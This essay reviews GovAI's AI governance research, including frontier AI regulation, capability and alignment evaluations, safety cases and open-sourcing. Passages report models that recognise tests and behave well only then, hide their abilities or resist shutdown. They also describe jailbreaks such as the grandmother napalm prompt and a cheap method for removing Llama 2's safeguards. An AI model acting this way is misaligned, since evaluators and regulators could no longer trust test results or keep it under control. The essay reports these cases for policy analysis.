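A model can show that two states would gain from an agreement, but it is little help in understanding how politicians would negotiate one. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines the most ambitious attempt to control a dangerous technology internationally, focusing on the years from 1944 to 1951, and draws lessons for later technologies.

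In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal gave the American government a plan for nuclear energy. The financier Bernard Baruch revised it and presented it to the United Nations in June. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), an International Atomic Development Authority would have owned and controlled every dangerous part of the nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium mines to enrichment plants. Because no state would have owned such plants, states would not have had to trust each other's promises to use them peacefully.

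The two versions differed over punishment. The Acheson-Lilienthal report relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate penalties, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baruch wanted swift punishment that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The Soviet Union would have had to accept inspections and give up its veto over punishment, while the United States kept its bombs until the system was working. Soviet diplomats wanted the bombs banned first. The talks dragged on until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb, according to *you need to know about the baruch plan*, an essay on the forum LessWrong.

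Zaidi and Dafoe found that a radical scheme can win broad support when a technology threatens human survival, but that the support can be "tenuous and cynical". A government can endorse international control only because it expects the other side to refuse and take the blame. They also concluded that secrecy can do harm, and that technical experts can be influential if they understand politics. In their account, policymakers mostly muddled through, with no grand strategy.

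Extracts in BlueDot's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* describe two conditions that make radical proposals more feasible: a spectacularly disruptive technology and a sense of crisis in international politics. Both existed in 1946, after atomic bombs had destroyed two cities. According to the extracts, governments may have to act on a future technology before seeing a comparable demonstration of its power.

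This single failed case can reveal obstacles, but it is poor evidence of what would overcome them. It is hard to know whether any offer would have satisfied Stalin. Nuclear diplomacy continued, and *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) notes that governments later agreed on test bans and non-proliferation rules. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear facilities but does not own them. A government might reasonably ask for full international control early, while preparing to settle for inspection.

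In his 2018 agenda, Dafoe expected states to be more likely to cooperate when they see great danger in competing, trust each other, agree on what compliance means, can check it quickly, lose little if someone cheats, and have little reason to cheat themselves. AI looked worse than other fields on the last four conditions. He was more hopeful about trust, since relations between China and the West seemed fairly cooperative for an arms race.

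### The Windfall Clause

GovAI also studied how people everywhere could share the benefits if one AI company became extraordinarily rich. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and five colleagues, including Garfinkel, Leung and Dafoe, proposed that companies promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high level. A company might sign because the promise would earn some goodwill and cost little today, since such profits are unlikely. Dafoe had suggested in 2018 that people might agree to share future wealth while nobody knew who would have it.

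The authors tied payments to gross world product, the world economy's total annual output. Their illustrative schedule works like income tax, with each rate applying only to profits within its band. The dollar amounts here assume a world economy of $100 trillion, about its size in 2022.

| Annual profit as a share of gross world product | Annual profit in dollars | Share of profit in this band that the company gives away |
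|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $100 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $100 billion to $1 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1 trillion to $10 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $10 trillion | 50% |

Apple, which made just under $100 billion in profit in its 2022 financial year, would have owed nothing. A company with $150 billion in profit would owe $500 million. One with $2 trillion would owe $9 billion on its profits in the second band and $200 billion on those in the third, for a total of $209 billion.

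The paper relied mainly on legal and economic analysis. It examined whether a company's directors could sign such a promise without breaching their duties to shareholders, and concluded that American corporate law would probably allow it. In the race model, a credible promise to share could also lower enmity a little, because losing is less bad when the winner shares.

Enforcement would be difficult. A company earning a tenth of the world's output could afford to fight in court, lobby governments or move its profits beyond the contract's reach. A voluntary promise also binds only those who sign, and companies that intend to keep all their profits have little reason to sign. The schedule sets out fairly precisely how much to pay, but deciding who should spend the money, and on whom, is a much harder political problem.

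### Misuse, standards and existing law

Some of GovAI's early work was closer to its later policy proposals. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report largely prepared by GovAI and the Future of Humanity Institute, covered threats such as automated hacking, drone attacks and fake videos. The report asked researchers to consider how others might abuse their work. It suggested exploring risk assessments before publication in areas of special concern, and ways to give people access to a system without fully releasing it. By GovAI's count, more than 50 news outlets covered the report.

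In *Standards for AI Governance* (2019), Peter Cihon argued that international technical standards could spread safe practices between laboratories and help states trust each other's AI. Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization already publish agreed ways of making and testing products, and trade rules encourage countries to adopt these standards. Cihon wanted AI developers and safety researchers to help write the standards for AI. His paper combines both kinds of GovAI research, since it proposes a practical tool partly as a remedy for competition. The proposal's weakness is that a standards committee needs reliable tests to write down, and in 2019 researchers had few for the dangers that most worried GovAI.

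In October 2021 Sophie-Charlotte Fischer, Leung, Anderljung and colleagues published a review of the powers that the American government already had over AI. According to GovAI's summary, they described each power's legal basis and past uses, then judged how plausibly the government could apply it to AI. They covered export controls, the screening of foreign investment, secrecy orders on patents, and the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct industry for national defence. Officials could use the review immediately to see what they could do without a new law, though it did not address when they should use these powers. Garfinkel wrote in the same year's annual report that GovAI planned to explore more policy development and help connect research with policy.

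### What a government could learn from this work

If a minister had asked GovAI in late 2022 what to require of a company about to release a powerful language model, its researchers could have warned that the release might push rivals to hurry, and that a small improvement in safety might lead everyone to take more risks. They could also have named standards bodies to work with and, for an American official, listed existing powers. They could have offered more to a diplomat preparing an agreement with a rival state: advice to keep the terms simple, make compliance easy to check, and limit what anyone can gain by cheating.

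The theoretical models usually predict the direction of an effect but rarely its size, because they depend on quantities nobody had measured. The historical work shows more clearly how negotiations fail than how to make them succeed. The minister could not have learned from any of these studies which AI models to test, what result should stop a release, or who should check the company's answer.

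## What did the 2023 paper on frontier AI regulation propose?

In July 2023, Anderljung and 23 co-authors proposed that governments oversee the most capable AI models from the start of development. They discussed licensing only for models that might cause large-scale harm.

"Frontier AI Regulation" argues that a general-purpose model may soon be able to do something very dangerous. Its developer may not know this before releasing it, may fail to stop people misusing it, and may be unable to take it back. Rules about how people use AI would then come too late, so the paper argues that some rules must apply while the company is still building the model. It adds that governments have to step in because companies are unlikely to do enough voluntarily.

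### Which models count as frontier models

For Anderljung and colleagues, a highly capable foundation model counts as a frontier model if it "could" do things dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely. They gave four examples of such capabilities:

- letting a non-expert design and make a new biological or chemical weapon
- producing very persuasive disinformation tailored to each recipient
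- carrying out cyberattacks of unprecedented power
- evading human control through deception.

The definition leaves out narrow systems, even dangerous ones. One group of researchers had used a drug-discovery system to generate more than 40,000 candidates for highly toxic molecules, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues left such systems to other laws, because someone who builds a tool for finding poisons usually knows what it can do and is therefore easier to hold liable.

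Because of the word "could", the definition includes models that nobody has shown to be dangerous. The authors thought that no model in public use in mid-2023 had reached the level of danger they feared, but they wanted regulators to assume that the next generation might.

This makes the definition hard to apply. If a rule covers training, a company needs to know whether the rule applies before it trains the model. But "Frontier AI Regulation" argued that nobody can reliably predict a model's dangerous capabilities. Its definition therefore calls for a judgement that, on its own account, regulators could not yet make. The paper acknowledged this and considered some substitutes in an appendix.

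The simplest way to decide which models to regulate was a compute threshold, such as 10²⁶ calculations. That was probably more than any developer had yet used to train a model, and would have cost around $100 million or more. A company can work out in advance whether it will cross the threshold, and one that can afford to cross it can probably afford to comply with the rules. But as algorithms improve, developers can build more capable models without reaching the threshold. Someone could also download a model just below the threshold and train it further.

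Another option was to regulate any model likely to outperform the best one already shown to be safe. The rules would then cover fewer models as evidence built up. But a new model may differ from the old one in its data or algorithm as well as its size, and a regulator would have to know which differences matter.

Some of the authors preferred to leave danger out of the definition and cover any attempt to exceed existing capabilities. The British government chose a definition of this kind in 2023, covering general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones (quoted in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, 2025). Anderljung and colleagues found none of the options fully satisfying. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed regulating large developers instead of particular models.

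### Why rules about use might come too late

*Frontier AI Regulation* based its case for early regulation on three problems. The first was the *unexpected capabilities problem*. As developers use more computing power and data, a language model gets steadily better at predicting the next word, the task it is trained on, but particular skills can appear suddenly. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Anderljung gave the example of multiplying two three-digit numbers. Successive models did this very badly, and then one could do it.

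People also find new abilities in models after release. Researchers had wide access to GPT-3 for nine months before discovering how much its answers improved when they told it to think step by step, as Anderljung and Korinek wrote in a follow-up article for *Lawfare* in January 2024.

Other researchers had argued that the sudden jumps are largely an illusion caused by all-or-nothing scoring. A model that gets more and more digits of an answer right still scores zero until it gets them all right. Anderljung and colleagues replied that all-or-nothing results are often the ones that matter, such as whether a self-driving car crashes, and that nobody knows in advance which smoother measure would predict them. The case for regulation doesn't really depend on this dispute, because a developer can fail to foresee a dangerous skill even if the skill improves gradually.

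A 2026 case supports the 2023 paper, with a qualification. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for its advanced cyber skills, which came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. But Anthropic found out about the skills before public release, and withheld the model partly because of them. Tests can therefore reveal an unplanned capability before release, though the International AI Safety Report 2026, quoted by Computer Weekly, describes new capabilities as "often difficult to predict, even for developers".

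The *deployment safety problem* is that developers cannot reliably control what a model does once people are using it. In April 2023 a user got ChatGPT to explain how to make napalm by asking it to play the user's dead grandmother reciting the instructions as a bedtime story. Developers can block a trick like that once they know about it.

Requests that are harmful only in some contexts are harder to block. A colleague of Anderljung's got GPT-4 to suggest a deceptive email that might lead a particular politician to click on a link. He told the model that he was a cybersecurity researcher studying such attacks. Real researchers make the same request, so the developer cannot tell from the wording alone whether the model should refuse it. Safeguards have improved since, but people can still get round them, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

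The *proliferation problem* is that capabilities spread. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to build but far less to run, so many more people could misuse a model than could build one. That February, Meta announced the language model LLaMA and offered its weights only to researchers who applied. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites.

Capabilities also spread when developers publish a model's weights, when thieves steal them, or when rivals build something similar. Outside researchers took two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins. "Frontier AI Regulation" described open-sourcing as an important public good for most models but called for more caution with frontier models, much as security researchers keep a software flaw secret until the maker has fixed it.

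The problems are worse in combination. A company might release a model without safeguards against a dangerous skill because nobody has noticed the skill. By the time someone finds it, criminals may have their own copies of the model. Rules for hospitals or power stations that use AI would not affect those criminals.

This argument is strongest for models whose weights the developer publishes. If a company keeps a model on its own servers, it can correct some mistakes by changing or withdrawing it. Even then, someone might steal the weights before release, or a user might do serious harm before the company reacts.

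### Standards, reports and compliance

"Frontier AI Regulation" proposed three "building blocks" for regulation. The first was a process for setting safety standards. AI developers would try out safer practices, and a wider group, including ethics and safety experts, academics and consumer representatives, would turn the best of them into standards. Governments could pay for research into testing and later make the standards compulsory. The paper acknowledged that a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities did not yet exist, an obstacle that Cihon's 2019 proposal for international standards had also faced.

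The second building block was information for regulators. Governments could invite companies to describe their models and plans, or require them to register and report. They could also send auditors and protect employees who disclose safety problems. Since some of this information would help thieves or hostile states, the paper proposed that regulators collect only what they needed and guard it closely.

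The third was a means of making companies comply, for which the authors considered three main options.

- **Self-regulation.** Companies follow voluntary standards, and outside bodies may certify that they do. This builds skills and habits that later regulation can use.
- **Enforcement by a supervisor.** The law makes the standards compulsory, and a public authority investigates and punishes breaches. It can name offenders and fine them, or in very serious cases shut them out of the market.
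- **Licensing.** A company needs permission before it releases a frontier model widely, and perhaps before it trains one.

Anderljung and colleagues thought self-regulation would probably not be enough, but their paper contains little argument for this. Anderljung explained why in his interview with 80,000 Hours, saying that competitive pressure would discourage companies from acting responsibly. This is essentially the structural argument of 2019, and the case for government involvement depends heavily on it.

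A licensing authority can prevent a company from breaking the rules, whereas a supervisor mostly acts afterwards. A licence for release would work much like the approval of a new medicine. The authors also saw reasons to license development. Before release, thieves can steal a model and staff may already be using it inside the company, and the company may never intend to release it. They pointed out that the United States requires special certificates for experimental aircraft and makes most people who handle certain dangerous pathogens register with the government. To get a development licence, a company might have to protect its models from theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each new training run.

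### How firmly did the authors recommend licensing?

The paper described licensing as "only warranted for the highest-risk AI activities", where evidence suggests a risk of large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation seem inadequate. It said that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. But regulating models like other high-risk industries "may become warranted" if they began to pose severe enough risks to public safety.

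*Frontier AI Regulation* was much firmer about the need for governments to be involved, and to start work on standards and tests, than about licensing. It did not call for licences in 2023 or say that they would certainly be needed later. GovAI's summary of the paper lists as an open question whether licensing would be "both warranted and feasible right now".

Anderljung himself went further, telling 80,000 Hours that his favourite system would require one licence to be a frontier developer and another to release a frontier model. He would probably also require a licence to train one. He said some of his co-authors were less certain that such a system was the right one.

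His public position became a little firmer over the next six months. In GovAI's summary, government intervention might mean binding rules, penalties "or perhaps" a licensing regime. Anderljung and Korinek reused the sentence in their *Lawfare* article but changed "or perhaps" to "and". They also suggested that for the riskiest systems a company might have to present a *safety case*, an argument with evidence that the system poses no unacceptable risk. The burden of proof would then fall on the company rather than the regulator.

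The evidence of possible large-scale harm is much stronger now than in 2023. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks in controlled tests. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks. Under the paper's criteria, this strengthens the case for licensing some models, but the criteria also require that other kinds of regulation seem inadequate, which a model's test results cannot show.

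### The four safety standards

All of these ways of securing compliance need standards to enforce. The authors suggested four initial standards, which they thought would also suit many less advanced models.

"Frontier AI Regulation" proposed that developers assess a model's risks by finding out what dangerous things it can do, and how reliably it does what its developer and users intend. The paper measured danger against what people could already do without the model. If instructions for a weapon are easy to find elsewhere, a model that repeats them adds little risk.

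These assessments cannot prove that a model is safe. As Anderljung described it, testers try as hard as they can to get a model to do something dangerous, and become more confident that it can't the longer they fail. Someone else might still succeed with a different prompt or an extra tool. A model that deliberately hid its abilities would be even harder to assess.

"Frontier AI Regulation" proposed that independent experts check the developer's work. They should have experience with advanced models, and enough access and time to test them realistically, because a shallow audit can give false reassurance. They should also publish their results or send them to a regulator, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. According to Anderljung, OpenAI had about 50 outside testers work on GPT-4 over six months. He thought this was "pretty good" but probably inadequate even for GPT-4.

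**Let the assessed risk decide the release.** The authors described four possible results, with an example of each:

| Result of the assessment | Example | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers simple school biology questions | Release it with no extra restrictions under frontier rules |
| No severe risk found, but significant uncertainty | An assistant that can read and combine scientific papers as well as a person, but has no new insights | Keep the weights from high-risk parties and monitor the model closely, perhaps for a year |
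| Some severe risks, but some safe uses | An assistant that can help create vaccines, but could also predict which pathogens would escape them | Check who the customers are, restrict risky uses and further training, and monitor the model closely |
| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reliably reduce | An assistant that can design a pathogen able to cause a pandemic like COVID-19 and order its manufacture | Do not release it, protect it from theft, and consider deleting it |

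*Frontier AI Regulation* gives clear examples but does not specify how likely or how large a harm must be to move a model from one row to the next. A regulator would have to set those thresholds, and the most important disputes with companies would probably be about them.

*Frontier AI Regulation* proposed that after releasing a model, a developer should repeat a lighter version of the assessment regularly, for example every three months, and before any large update. The developer should also collect incident reports and be able to withdraw the model quickly.

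The authors listed further standards that might suit only frontier models. A developer could avoid using far more computing power to train a model than went into the largest model known to be safe. It could also experiment on small versions of a planned model to predict what the full version could do.

### One model from planning to monitoring

Suppose a company plans a model called Heron, which will take 3 × 10²⁶ calculations to train, in a country where frontier rules apply above 10²⁶. The largest model known to be safe used 10²⁶, so Heron's threefold increase is within the fourfold increase that the country's standards allow. The company trains some small versions, which show no worrying abilities. It tells the regulator about its plans and tightens its security. If the country requires a licence to develop such models, the company must now wait for one.

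Training takes several months, and the company tests saved copies of Heron along the way. Halfway through, one copy gives useful advice on altering viruses, which the small versions never did. The company limits staff access and tests more often. The paper suggests such tests during training but does not say what result should make a company stop.

When training ends, the company's staff and outside biologists try to get dangerous help from Heron. They conclude that it poses some severe risks but has many safe uses. The company therefore decides to run Heron only on its own servers, check customers' identities, and let only vetted laboratories ask detailed questions about viruses.

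How the company can release Heron depends on the means of compliance. Under self-regulation, it releases Heron when it is satisfied. With a supervisor, it can also release Heron when it likes, but the supervisor may fine it for skipping a required test. Under a release licence, it must first send its evidence to the regulator, which can demand more tests or refuse permission.

Three months after release, users connect Heron to software for planning laboratory work, and the combination can do things that the testers never saw. The company repeats its assessment, blocks the connection and reports the incident. It can block the connection because Heron still runs on the company's servers. If the company had published the weights, users could have kept running their own copies.

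### Caveats and exclusions

"Frontier AI Regulation" acknowledges how much was uncertain. Its whole approach assumes that only a few well-funded companies can build the most dangerous models. If millions of people could build them, the paper suggests, governments might do better to regulate how people use AI and to protect society against dangerous uses.

They also worried that companies would move to countries with looser rules. One remedy was to apply the rules to any model offered to a country's residents, wherever its developer is based. A company that wanted those customers would then gain little by moving.

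The authors also warned that regulation could do harm. Badly designed rules could slow useful innovation and even safety research. Licences could concentrate power in the companies that held them, and a corrupt or authoritarian government could abuse its control over AI. Regulators who rely on companies for expertise might come to favour them. The authors suggested some protections, such as competition law, subsidies for smaller developers and a waiting period before regulators can take jobs in the industry. They did not work these out in detail or say which agency should be in charge.

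"Frontier AI Regulation" says little about international agreements, which had been central to GovAI's earlier work. It expresses the hope that the United States or Britain would act first and that allies would join them later. It leaves the harms of existing AI systems mainly to other policies. It also welcomes measures that would make society harder to attack, such as having companies that make DNA screen their orders for dangerous sequences, but does not examine them.

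The most important omission from "Frontier AI Regulation" was structural risk. The paper attributed the harms it had in mind to "intentional misuse or accident", citing Zwetsloot and Dafoe's 2019 article, which had criticised people for considering only those two categories. Mass unemployment, or a war that starts because AI has exposed one side's hidden missiles, would fall outside the 2023 proposals. This was a choice about the paper's scope, and Anderljung still worried about such risks. In the 80,000 Hours interview he said he was "pretty worried" about competition between states.

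### A broad coalition and a cautious paper

Eight of the 24 authors listed an AI company or its research arm as an affiliation: four OpenAI, two Google DeepMind, one Microsoft and one Cohere For AI. A ninth worked on the paper as a contractor for OpenAI. Of the six lead authors, Joslyn Barnhart was at Google DeepMind, and Leung and O'Keefe were at OpenAI. O'Keefe had earlier led the work on the Windfall Clause. Anderljung, Anton Korinek, Jonas Schuett and Robert Trager listed GovAI. The rest came from universities, think tanks and a law firm.

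According to a note in the paper, authorship does not imply agreement with every claim or endorsement by an author's employer. OpenAI nevertheless listed the paper among its publications on 6 July 2023.

Readers had good reason to be wary, since some of the authors worked for companies that the rules would cover. Those companies might prefer weak rules, or rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. In GovAI's summary, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager called this suspicion "healthy" and asked readers to look closely at the arguments.

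A critic on the forum LessWrong thought the paper asked for far too little, calling its proposals "unambitious" and writing that it "halfheartedly suggests licensing". The paper did not call for government oversight of training or computing power, or say when a company should stop training a model. The critic especially objected to a passage that reserved the harshest penalties for companies that repeatedly ignored a regulator, because even one breach would be too many if a model might kill everyone. The critic also believed that the authors were worried about human extinction and had toned this down.

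Part of this criticism is too harsh. The paper suggests licences for development, tests during training, and safety conditions that a company might have to meet before training begins. Justin Bullock, a co-author, pointed out that a development licence might involve government oversight. He also doubted that any system could guarantee perfect compliance, or that the models of the time required it. But the critic was right that the paper sets no clear point at which training should stop.

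Bullock accepted that the proposals were not ambitious and said they were not meant to be. The authors had looked for next steps that people from companies, universities and non-profits could all support. The critic was not fully persuaded, believing that two other papers from the same period had won broad support for stronger recommendations.

Anderljung largely agreed with the critic about policy. He wrote that governments would need something like licensing or advance approval for releases, and ideally for decisions to train particularly risky models. Cloud providers might have to check that anyone buying large amounts of computing power had the right licence. He thought the world needed "the more intense versions" of the paper's proposals, but he was uneasy about imposing rules while the standards behind them were so undeveloped.

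He defended the paper mainly as a way to build a fairly broad coalition in favour of regulating frontier models. Having many authors often weakens a paper's recommendations, he wrote, but he thought the coalition was worth it. He also thought that loud calls by AI companies for strict regulation could backfire, because people might suspect their motives. Even the paper's conditional discussion of licensing met resistance. Within days, Howard (2023) argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that strict licensing would concentrate power, although he was among those thanked in the paper for their feedback.

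Anderljung's explanation fits what another co-author, Avin, did. Avin's *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint* (2023) described the paper as setting out the challenges "in broad terms" and gave his own, more detailed plan for combining different kinds of regulation. The author list is therefore good evidence that people at several leading AI companies were willing to put their names to a call for government regulation, but weak evidence that they supported licensing, because no author had to agree with every claim.

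## What did GovAI propose on testing, company practice and computing power?

Anderljung and his co-authors had not given regulators mature tests or a satisfactory way to identify the models that needed testing. GovAI researchers worked on these gaps in papers published between May 2023 and October 2024, several of them co-written with AI company staff. Most of the papers offer advice to a single developer or a single regulator. They discuss competition between developers mainly as the reason someone has to monitor what developers do.

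### Two kinds of test

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) came out in May 2023, two months before the paper on frontier regulation, and described two kinds of test. Dangerous capability evaluations measure what a model could do, while alignment evaluations measure what it tends to do, such as whether it pursues goals that nobody gave it or resists being shut down. Shevlane worked at Google DeepMind, and Dafoe, Garfinkel and Anderljung were among the 21 authors.

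Their rule of thumb was that a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. Extreme harm meant, for instance, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. To release such a model, the developer would need very strong controls on users and very strong evidence from alignment evaluations.

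Some early capability tests were simple. Google DeepMind was developing a game to measure manipulation, in which a model tries to get an unsuspecting person to say a chosen word. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 and Claude could spread and support themselves without human help. Alignment is harder to test, because a model has to behave well across a huge range of situations. A model's statement that it does not mind being switched off is poor evidence of what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent that.

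Shevlane and colleagues wanted the results to feed into decisions at each stage:

- Bad results from earlier or smaller models should make the developer delay training, and bad results during training should make it pause. It can then look for the cause, change its methods or settle for a weaker model.
- Release happens in steps, to a few users and then to more as evidence of safety builds up. Staff who use the model inside the company count too, since a coding assistant could slip flaws into the company's own software.
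- Security has to guard against thieves, insiders and the model itself. The developer might isolate the model, monitor it and require two people to approve any change to the system.

They also wanted developers to report results to regulators, researchers and one another, but saw that this could backfire. A company that learns from a rival's results that it is falling behind may rush its own release and spend less time on safety. They suggested that developers tell each other promptly about alignment problems, but about dangerous abilities only when a model passes some high threshold.

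That passage describes structural risk without using the term. Elsewhere Shevlane and colleagues left structural risks out because they depend heavily on things outside the model. That is a good reason, since no test of a model can reveal whether its developer's rivals are about to cut corners.

### Models that recognise the test

Shevlane and colleagues listed the ability to tell a test from real use among nine dangerous capabilities. They warned that a model with this ability might behave well only during tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench* that frontier models can often recognise evaluations, and they built a tool to measure how easily models spot each one.

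*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) collects evidence that AI models sometimes recognise when they are being tested. Researchers found internal signs that a model thought it was being tested in about 26% of problems from a standard coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations on Claude.ai. Claude Opus 4.7 said it suspected a test in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. OpenAI trained models to scheme less and saw less covert behaviour, but the training also made the models more aware of their situation, so they may have improved partly because they knew they were being tested.

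Researchers have not settled how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models voiced suspicion extremely rarely in its tests, though a model may suspect a test without writing that down. It also cites an Anthropic experiment in which researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, and the model then misbehaved more often in some staged situations that tempted it to do so. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were in a test behaved much as they did otherwise. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), other researchers found that the effect differed between models in both direction and size.

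One outside evaluator has declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* notes. That decision seems reasonable. A bad result is still strong evidence of danger, since a model that helps with a weapon in a test is evidently able to do so. But a good result is weaker evidence of safety than it was in 2023, especially in an alignment evaluation.

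A partial remedy is to adjust a model's internal workings so that it behaves in a test as it does with real users. Researchers did this with one model, which they had trained to behave differently when it recognised a test. The method requires access to the model's internal workings, so an auditor who can only send the model questions could not use it.

### A survey of experts

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey from April and May 2023 that asked experts what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do. The paper uses AGI to mean systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Of the 92 people invited, 51 replied. Each respondent rated up to 50 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

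On average, 85% of respondents agreed with a statement and under 5% disagreed. All but one of the 50 practices won majority support. Several, including testing for dangerous capabilities and audits by outsiders, had the agreement of 98%. The differences between practices are more informative than the overall level:

| What AGI companies should do | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assess risks before release | 1.9 |
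| Test for dangerous capabilities | 1.9 |
| Have outsiders audit their models | 1.8 |
| Pause development if they find dangerous capabilities | 1.6 |
| Register large training runs with a state body | 1.1 |
| Notify a state body before releasing a powerful model | 0.9 |
| Scrutinise one another | 0.7 |
| Avoid releasing models far more capable than any existing one | 0.6 |
| Notify other AGI companies before releasing a powerful model | 0.4 |

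Support was strongest for things a company can do alone or with a hired auditor. It was weaker for practices that involve governments, and weakest for practices that would hold a company back or expose it to its rivals. Schuett and colleagues did not ask respondents for their reasons, but thought some might have considered it unrealistic for companies to notify each other.

The high overall agreement partly reflects who answered. About half the respondents worked at AGI companies, and they agreed with the statements more than academics or non-profit staff did. The researchers chose whom to invite and acknowledged that they had probably favoured people they knew. Those who replied may also have been more supportive than those who did not. Few respondents came from fields such as aviation or nuclear safety, which have long experience of similar practices. The statements were also abstract,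 so respondents could easily agree that outsiders should audit a model without considering who would pick the auditors, what they could see or whether they could stop a release.

The survey is decent evidence that a small field agreed on which practices were good in spring 2023, but weaker evidence of what companies would do under pressure. The statements were about what AGI companies in general should do, so a respondent could agree with all of them and still expect a company to drop a practice that its rivals ignored.

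### Arguing that a system is safe enough

A company could follow every practice on the list and still release a dangerous model. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues therefore developed the idea of a safety case, which Anderljung and Korinek had suggested in January 2024. A safety case is an argument that a particular system is safe enough in a particular setting. An independent reviewer examines it, and a board or regulator then decides.

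Their example is a model with a trillion parameters that anyone with a free account can use. The developer has to show that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The developer argues that the model lacks the ability to cause such harm, citing tests and expert opinion. The case allows for a year of improvements in how people prompt the model and connect it to other software, after which the developer must write a new one.

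Nobody could confirm such a small chance by observation, since even a thousand models of this kind running for a century would provide only 100,000 years of experience. The figure has to rest on the claim that the model lacks the necessary abilities. Once a model has them, the developer would have to argue that its safeguards work or that the model will not use its abilities to do harm, and the second argument faces the problem with alignment evaluations. Buhl and colleagues said that researchers did not yet know how to assure the safety of such systems, and they offered the example only to show the form of a safety case.

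Industries such as nuclear power and petrochemicals have long used safety cases. Practitioners mostly think safety cases work, but there is little hard evidence that they do, and critics say they can create false confidence. AI companies still adopted the idea quickly. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written safety cases into their safety frameworks. It argues that work on safety cases for AI alignment pays too little attention to managing hazards throughout a system's life. Buhl and colleagues had listed managing hazards this way as one use of a safety case, but their main example was deciding whether to release a system.

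### Principles or rules?

A regulator that accepts safety cases lets companies choose how to meet a general goal. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defended this approach for the early years of regulation. A principle might require that frontier systems be "safe and secure", while a rule might specify the exact test protocol a developer must follow. Rules are clearer and easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles last longer but leave more uncertainty about what the law requires.

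They recommended starting mostly with principles under close supervision, building up the regulator's expertise urgently, and adding more rules as good practice became clear. A few rules could come immediately, such as a list of what developers must report. Supervision might include officials who work permanently in a company's offices.

The argument depends on seven stated assumptions, two of which are in tension. One is that regulators have limited expertise and information, and the other is that they are better at judging a company's safety practices than at writing detailed rules. This is plausible, because people can judge work they couldn't have produced themselves. But a regulator that has learned the subject from the company it is judging is easy to mislead, and Buhl and colleagues warned that such a regulator might let a weak safety case through.

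Schuett and colleagues assumed that the market would push developers to spend too little on safety, and admitted that this could support either principles or rules. A company under pressure may abuse the freedom that a principle gives it, or obey the letter of a rule and ignore its purpose. They also noted that American nuclear regulation began with concrete rules and later became more principle-based, the reverse of the order they proposed. Their case for starting with principles is strongest where nobody yet knows which safety practices work, which was largely true in 2024.

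### Who should get the weights?

Supervision of this kind depends on the company still controlling its model. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued that some models likely to appear soon would be too risky to open-source, at least at first. Like Anderljung and colleagues, they thought openness was usually beneficial.

They argue that models differ from ordinary software in who benefits from openness. Publishing code mostly helps defenders, because other programmers find its flaws and fix them. But once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with the skill can remove the safeguards or train in new abilities. Flaws in a model also take longer to understand and are harder to repair, and nobody can make users install the repair. Removing safeguards can be cheap. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry,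 Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites researchers who removed them from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one processor and $200.

Seger and colleagues looked for other ways to get the benefits of openness, which they listed as outside scrutiny, faster progress and wider control over AI. A company could release a model in stages, give researchers and auditors special access, or let the public have a say in its decisions. Special access could probably replace much of the scrutiny, but it does less to widen control because the company still decides who gets access.

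*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) uses much the same comparison as the frontier paper, assessing how much risk open models add to that from closed models and older technology such as web search. Seger and colleagues were worried about future models that would add a great deal of risk, so the two positions are compatible, but under this comparison anyone who wants to restrict a particular model must show that it adds risk. One argument for caution is that a company that waits can still publish the weights later. Even among the experts in the 2023 survey, nearly 14% disagreed that companies should refrain from unsafe open-sourcing.

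### Certifying countries

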